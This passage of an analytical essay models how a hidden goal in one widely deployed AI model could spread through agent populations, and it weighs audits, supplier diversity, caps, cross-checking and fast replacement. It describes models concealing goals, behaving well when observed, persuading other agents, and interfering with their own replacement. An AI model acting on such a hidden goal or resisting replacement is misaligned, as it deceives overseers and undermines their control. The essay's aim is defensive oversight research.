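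Anthropic argues in part that it hasn't seen such misalignment in earlier models, which it trained in similar ways. This is evidence for a low *q* only to the extent that similar training produces similar results. The more convincing the argument is, the more reason there is to think that similarly trained models would fail together.

The risk depends heavily on what number "very unlikely" stands for. Suppose *q* is either 1% or 9%, with an even chance of each. The average is still 5%, and so is the risk with one model. With ten independent models that share a goal, the risk is 0.011% if *q* is 1% and 5.4% if it is 9%, nearly 500 times as much. The average of the two is 2.7%, more than double the 1.2% that comes from using 5% in the formula. For twenty models, the average is about 1.5%, while using 5% gives 0.26%.

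Uncertainty about *q* therefore acts like a correlation between the models, even if nothing else connects them.

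## Choosing what to do about it

Nobody yet knows how likely M is to be misaligned, but its developer and users can still reduce the risk. Each of the main remedies changes a different quantity, so one that protects one population may not help another.

| Remedy | What it changes | When it does little |
|---|---|---|
| Examine a model more thoroughly before wide release | Lowers *q* | The examiners miss the hidden goal |
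| Cap a model's share of a critical population | Lowers *s* | The cap is above *τ* / *e* |
| Buy from independent developers | Lowers the correlation between failures | The developers share a teacher model, data or methods |
| Limit how much agents influence one another | Raises *τ* | M already makes most of the decisions itself |
| Keep the means to replace a model quickly | Gives zealots less time | Nobody notices the problem, or the other agents stay persuaded |

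If the threshold is 25%, capping M's share below 25% stops M from tipping the rest by itself. If M acts on its goal only half the time, a cap below 50% is enough. A cap that is too high can make things worse. If M always acts on its goal, cutting its share from 100% to 50% leaves it able to tip the others and makes room for a second model that could do the same.

An organisation can raise the threshold by having agents wait for several reports that agree, or by giving them a clear rule like the one that protected Magistrali and Shani's agents. It can also have them read original price lists instead of one another's summaries. But in the mathematical models, waiting for confirmation never raises the threshold above 50%, and agents that listen to one another less will also miss useful warnings.

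### Examining a model before release

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how small groups could use AI to seize power, recommends "alignment audits", investigations into whether a model has hidden objectives. It says auditors should have access to the model's internals and training data, and ideally to the training code and its change history. Planting a hidden loyalty in a model may take unusual techniques, which are much easier to spot in these materials than in conversation with the model.

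Forethought also suggests recording a digital fingerprint of the weights right after training. Anyone could then check that a copy has the weights the auditors examined, so one audit could cover every copy.

Suppose an audit catches a fraction *d* of misaligned models, and developers never release the ones it catches. The chance that a released model is misaligned then falls from *q* to *q*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *qd*). If *q* is 5% and *d* is 80%, the chance falls to about 1%. Researchers can measure *d* on models with planted goals, but nobody knows *d* for goals that arose by accident, because measuring it would require knowing which models have them.

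### The case for several suppliers

Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. It mainly worries that the head of an AI company could secretly make the company's models loyal to one person, and that those models would later run military systems. It proposes capping each provider's share of autonomous weapons so that even if a provider had subverted every weapon it supplied, it would not have enough for a coup.

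Different providers can still depend on the same AI project. If three arms manufacturers all use one project's models to design or pilot their weapons, that project could subvert all three. Forethought therefore wants the models to come from different projects. It also hopes that these models could monitor one another, as long as no project is far ahead of the rest.

This advice helps more against planted loyalties than against accidental misalignment. *AI in Government* (prue, 2025) also argues for varied suppliers, but warns that the leading laboratories use similar designs and training methods and overlapping data, so their models may fail together. It proposes the strictest requirements for national security, courts and essential infrastructure, and lighter ones elsewhere.

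As a precedent for varying AI hardware, prue cites a US Department of Defense policy from the 1960s to the 1980s, which required that at least two factories be able to make each critical electronic part. For AI models, this precedent supports having a backup supplier more than variety. Two factories making the same chip protect a buyer against a fire at one of them, but both will reproduce a flaw in the design. Buying M through two cloud companies has the same limitation.

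### What variety costs

A second supplier's model may be worse. When Anthropic's Fable 5 came out in June 2026, it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on every major benchmark, according to *Fable 5 vs GPT 5.5* (Constantin, 2026). A buyer who insisted on using models from both companies would have given some of the work to the weaker one.

For many jobs that may hardly matter, because businesses often choose weaker models anyway to save money. *Businesses Are Shunning Anthropic's Fable 5 for Cheaper Models* (Wright, 2026) reports data on 70,000 businesses from the payments company Ramp. In August, Fable 5 brought in only 11% of Anthropic's revenue from business customers, far less than the older and cheaper Opus 4.8.

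More models also mean more to examine. Suppose there is enough money to examine one model well enough to catch 80% of hidden goals. If each quarter of the money has the same independent chance of finding a goal, spreading it over four models catches only about a third of the hidden goals in each. These are the chances that one goal reaches a 25% threshold, if *q* is 5% before any examination and the models have equal shares, fail independently and would share a goal:

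| Models | No examination | Same total budget, spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 12.9% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 0.75% |

Using four models is the worst choice in both columns. Examining one model thoroughly does about as well as using ten unexamined models, and it has an advantage if models tend to fail together. If Hubinger is right that later systems will inherit the alignment or misalignment of the first advanced one, most of the effort should go into examining that first system.

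Forethought advises against centralising AI development unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. It acknowledges, however, that a single central project might reduce the pressure to race, spend more on safety and protect its models better against theft.

### One fault and one repair

When copies share weights, they also share any fault in those weights, and replacing the weights repairs every copy. An update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, shows how fast a fault can spread this way and how fast a developer can remove it.

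OpenAI released the GPT‑4o update on April 24 and 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

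By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm without changing the weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

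Repair was quick partly because OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself. A developer whose models anyone can download, such as DeepSeek, can publish a corrected version but can't make other firms install it. The update had introduced the fault, so OpenAI could also restore the previous version. If M's hidden goal arose in its base model, earlier versions of M built on that base might have the goal too.

Even a perfect repair of the weights would not erase notes that copies may have saved, which could pass the goal on. Other agents may also keep the opinion they adopted from the zealots, as they did in some experiments after the zealots had gone.

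Because everyone used the same model, the faulty update also reached every user within two days. OpenAI has since said it may let volunteers try some updates before general release. Such a trial would in effect temporarily limit the share of users on the new version.

### Would anyone find a concealed goal as quickly?

GPT-4o did not hide its sycophancy, yet OpenAI's checks before release did not stop it. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the positive results and released the update. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in the release process.

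Developers would find it even harder to prepare a test for a goal nobody had thought of. OpenAI could add an evaluation for sycophancy once it knew what to look for, but a developer would test for favouritism towards supplier A only if someone already suspected it. A model that hid its goal might also behave well whenever people seemed likely to be checking.

Wide use creates more chances to notice misalignment. Suppose that each week one in a million of ChatGPT's 500 million users has a conversation that triggers a secret loyalty. If the model acts on the loyalty 70% of the time, as Lamerton and Roger's models did, it will do so about 350 times a week. Someone who collected these cases could see a pattern, but each user sees only one slightly odd answer. Sycophancy was easier to spot because many people could see it in their own conversations.

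A concealed goal would therefore probably take much longer than five days to find, though nobody has good evidence on how long. Using a single model would help investigators, because every suspicious case would be evidence about the same weights. With ten models, they would first have to sort the cases by model, and they would have fewer cases for each.

How much a delay in repair matters depends on how often agents exchange information. In the voter model, if 40% of agents are zealots for A and everyone else starts with B, about 86% of the others will back A after five rounds. A repair that takes five days will prevent nearly all of that shift if a round lasts a month, but if a round lasts a day, most of the others will already back A by the time the repair is finished.

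### Replacing a model in a hurry

In June 2026 the US government unintentionally tested what happens when a leading model becomes unavailable. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. On June 12 the government barred foreign nationals from using them, after learning of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time. Fable 5 returned on July 1, a day after the government lifted the controls, but customers using it through other companies' cloud services had to wait longer.

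Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and apologises to customers for the disruption. A developer can evidently withdraw very quickly a model it hosts, but the episode reveals much less about how well customers can manage without it.

*AI商业模式遭冲击*, a Chinese-language article by 赵 that draws on *Financial Times* reporting, says the disruption slowed Anthropic's revenue growth in June. Growth then resumed, and annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. Analysts and investors said that once Fable 5 was back, customers cared more about price and performance than about the risk of another withdrawal. Revenue can't show how many agents stopped working, what replaced them or how much worse the replacements were, and there seem to be no public figures on any of this.

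It was also an easy test. The models had been out for only three days, so few customers can have built much on them, and all of Anthropic's other models stayed available. Withdrawing Opus 4.8 would have been a harder test, since businesses were still spending far more on it than on Fable 5 two months later.

Another withdrawal is possible. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the government's approach as a de facto licensing system and notes that, as of October, the administration had not published its framework for AI models. Customers therefore have little basis for predicting which model might be withdrawn next.

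Consultants responded to the withdrawal with practical advice. Forrester's *Total Recall* recommends software that can redirect work to another provider, backup models that customers have already tested, and a list of every process that names a specific model. Gartner warns customers not to rely on Anthropic's automatic switch to its other models, and advises them to choose a backup according to how risky each job is.

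Gartner's warning matters even more for misalignment than for an outage. If Fable 5 is unavailable, Opus 4.8 is a convenient substitute. But if investigators find a hidden goal in Fable 5, Anthropic's other models may have learned it too, so the backup should come from another developer. DesignRush's *Fable 5 Shutdown Exposes Every Agency's AI Blind Spot* suggests that companies already using several model families are best placed to cope. This is plausible, but a company that uses one family for coding and another for customer service may not have a tested backup for either job.

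Replacing a model shouldn't depend on that model. If copies of M manage the software that assigns work to models, M could interfere with its own replacement. Similarly, Forethought proposes hard-coded off-switches for autonomous weapons, so that stopping them doesn't rely on a neural network behaving as intended.

### A decision for one organisation

Suppose a hospital group has 1,000 agents that order supplies and arrange deliveries. Of these, 800 run on M and 200 on N, a model from another company. Each model has a 5% chance of being misaligned, independently of the other. If both were misaligned, they would share a goal. A misaligned model always acts on its goal, and the threshold is 25%.

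The group should first use its message logs to find out which agents read one another's output, and M's share in each set. This takes little work and may change the group's estimate of the risk. For example, 500 of M's copies might be in teams that use only M, while the other 300 work with all 200 of N's. In the M-only teams, M's goals would determine what the team does. In the mixed teams, N would have 40% of the agents, enough to sway the rest, even though its 20% share of the whole organisation looks safe.

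Either model could tip the mixed teams, so their risk is 9.8%, nearly twice that of the M-only teams. The group could lower it to 5% without buying anything by swapping 100 of the mixed teams' N agents for 100 M agents from the M-only teams. N would then make up 20% of the agents in both places, and the teams that had only M would gain some agents that might notice if M went wrong. But the group shouldn't rely on a narrow margin, because few thresholds are known to within five percentage points.

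Next, the group should check whether N is independent of M. If N's developer trained it on M's outputs, the two could share a goal as a result. The group should also move one team from M to N for a day and record how long the switch takes and which jobs fail. Measuring the threshold can wait, since M is far above any likely value.

If all the agents read one another's output, these are the chances that one goal reaches 25%:

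| Arrangement | Risk |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 agents on M | 5% |
| 800 on M and 200 on N | 5% |
| 500 on each | 9.8% |
| 200 on each of five models | 2.3% |

Two equal models are worse than one here because if either is misaligned, its agents can tip the other's. Two would be better only if a goal needed the support of more than half the agents to succeed, because both models would then have to be misaligned, which has a 0.25% chance. Five models lower the risk, but the group would have to examine and maintain all five.

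The group could get more from N by having it check M's work. Suppose N has to approve each large order M proposes. If M is misaligned, a biased order goes through when N shares M's goal or when an honest N misses the bias. If an honest N misses 30% of biased orders, the chance that M is misaligned and a given biased order gets through is 5% × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3), or about 1.7%.

N doesn't need to be as trustworthy as M for this job. If N had a 20% chance of being misaligned, the figure would rise only to 2.2%, whereas giving N half the agents would make the risk of tipping 24%. A misaligned N could still block good orders, so a staff member would have to settle disagreements.

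The hospital group can measure N's miss rate by mixing deliberately biased orders in with the real ones. If N catches most of them, paying for N to check large orders is worthwhile, and the one-day trial will show whether N can also serve as the backup. If N misses nine out of ten, the risk is still 4.5%, and the money would be better spent examining M more closely.
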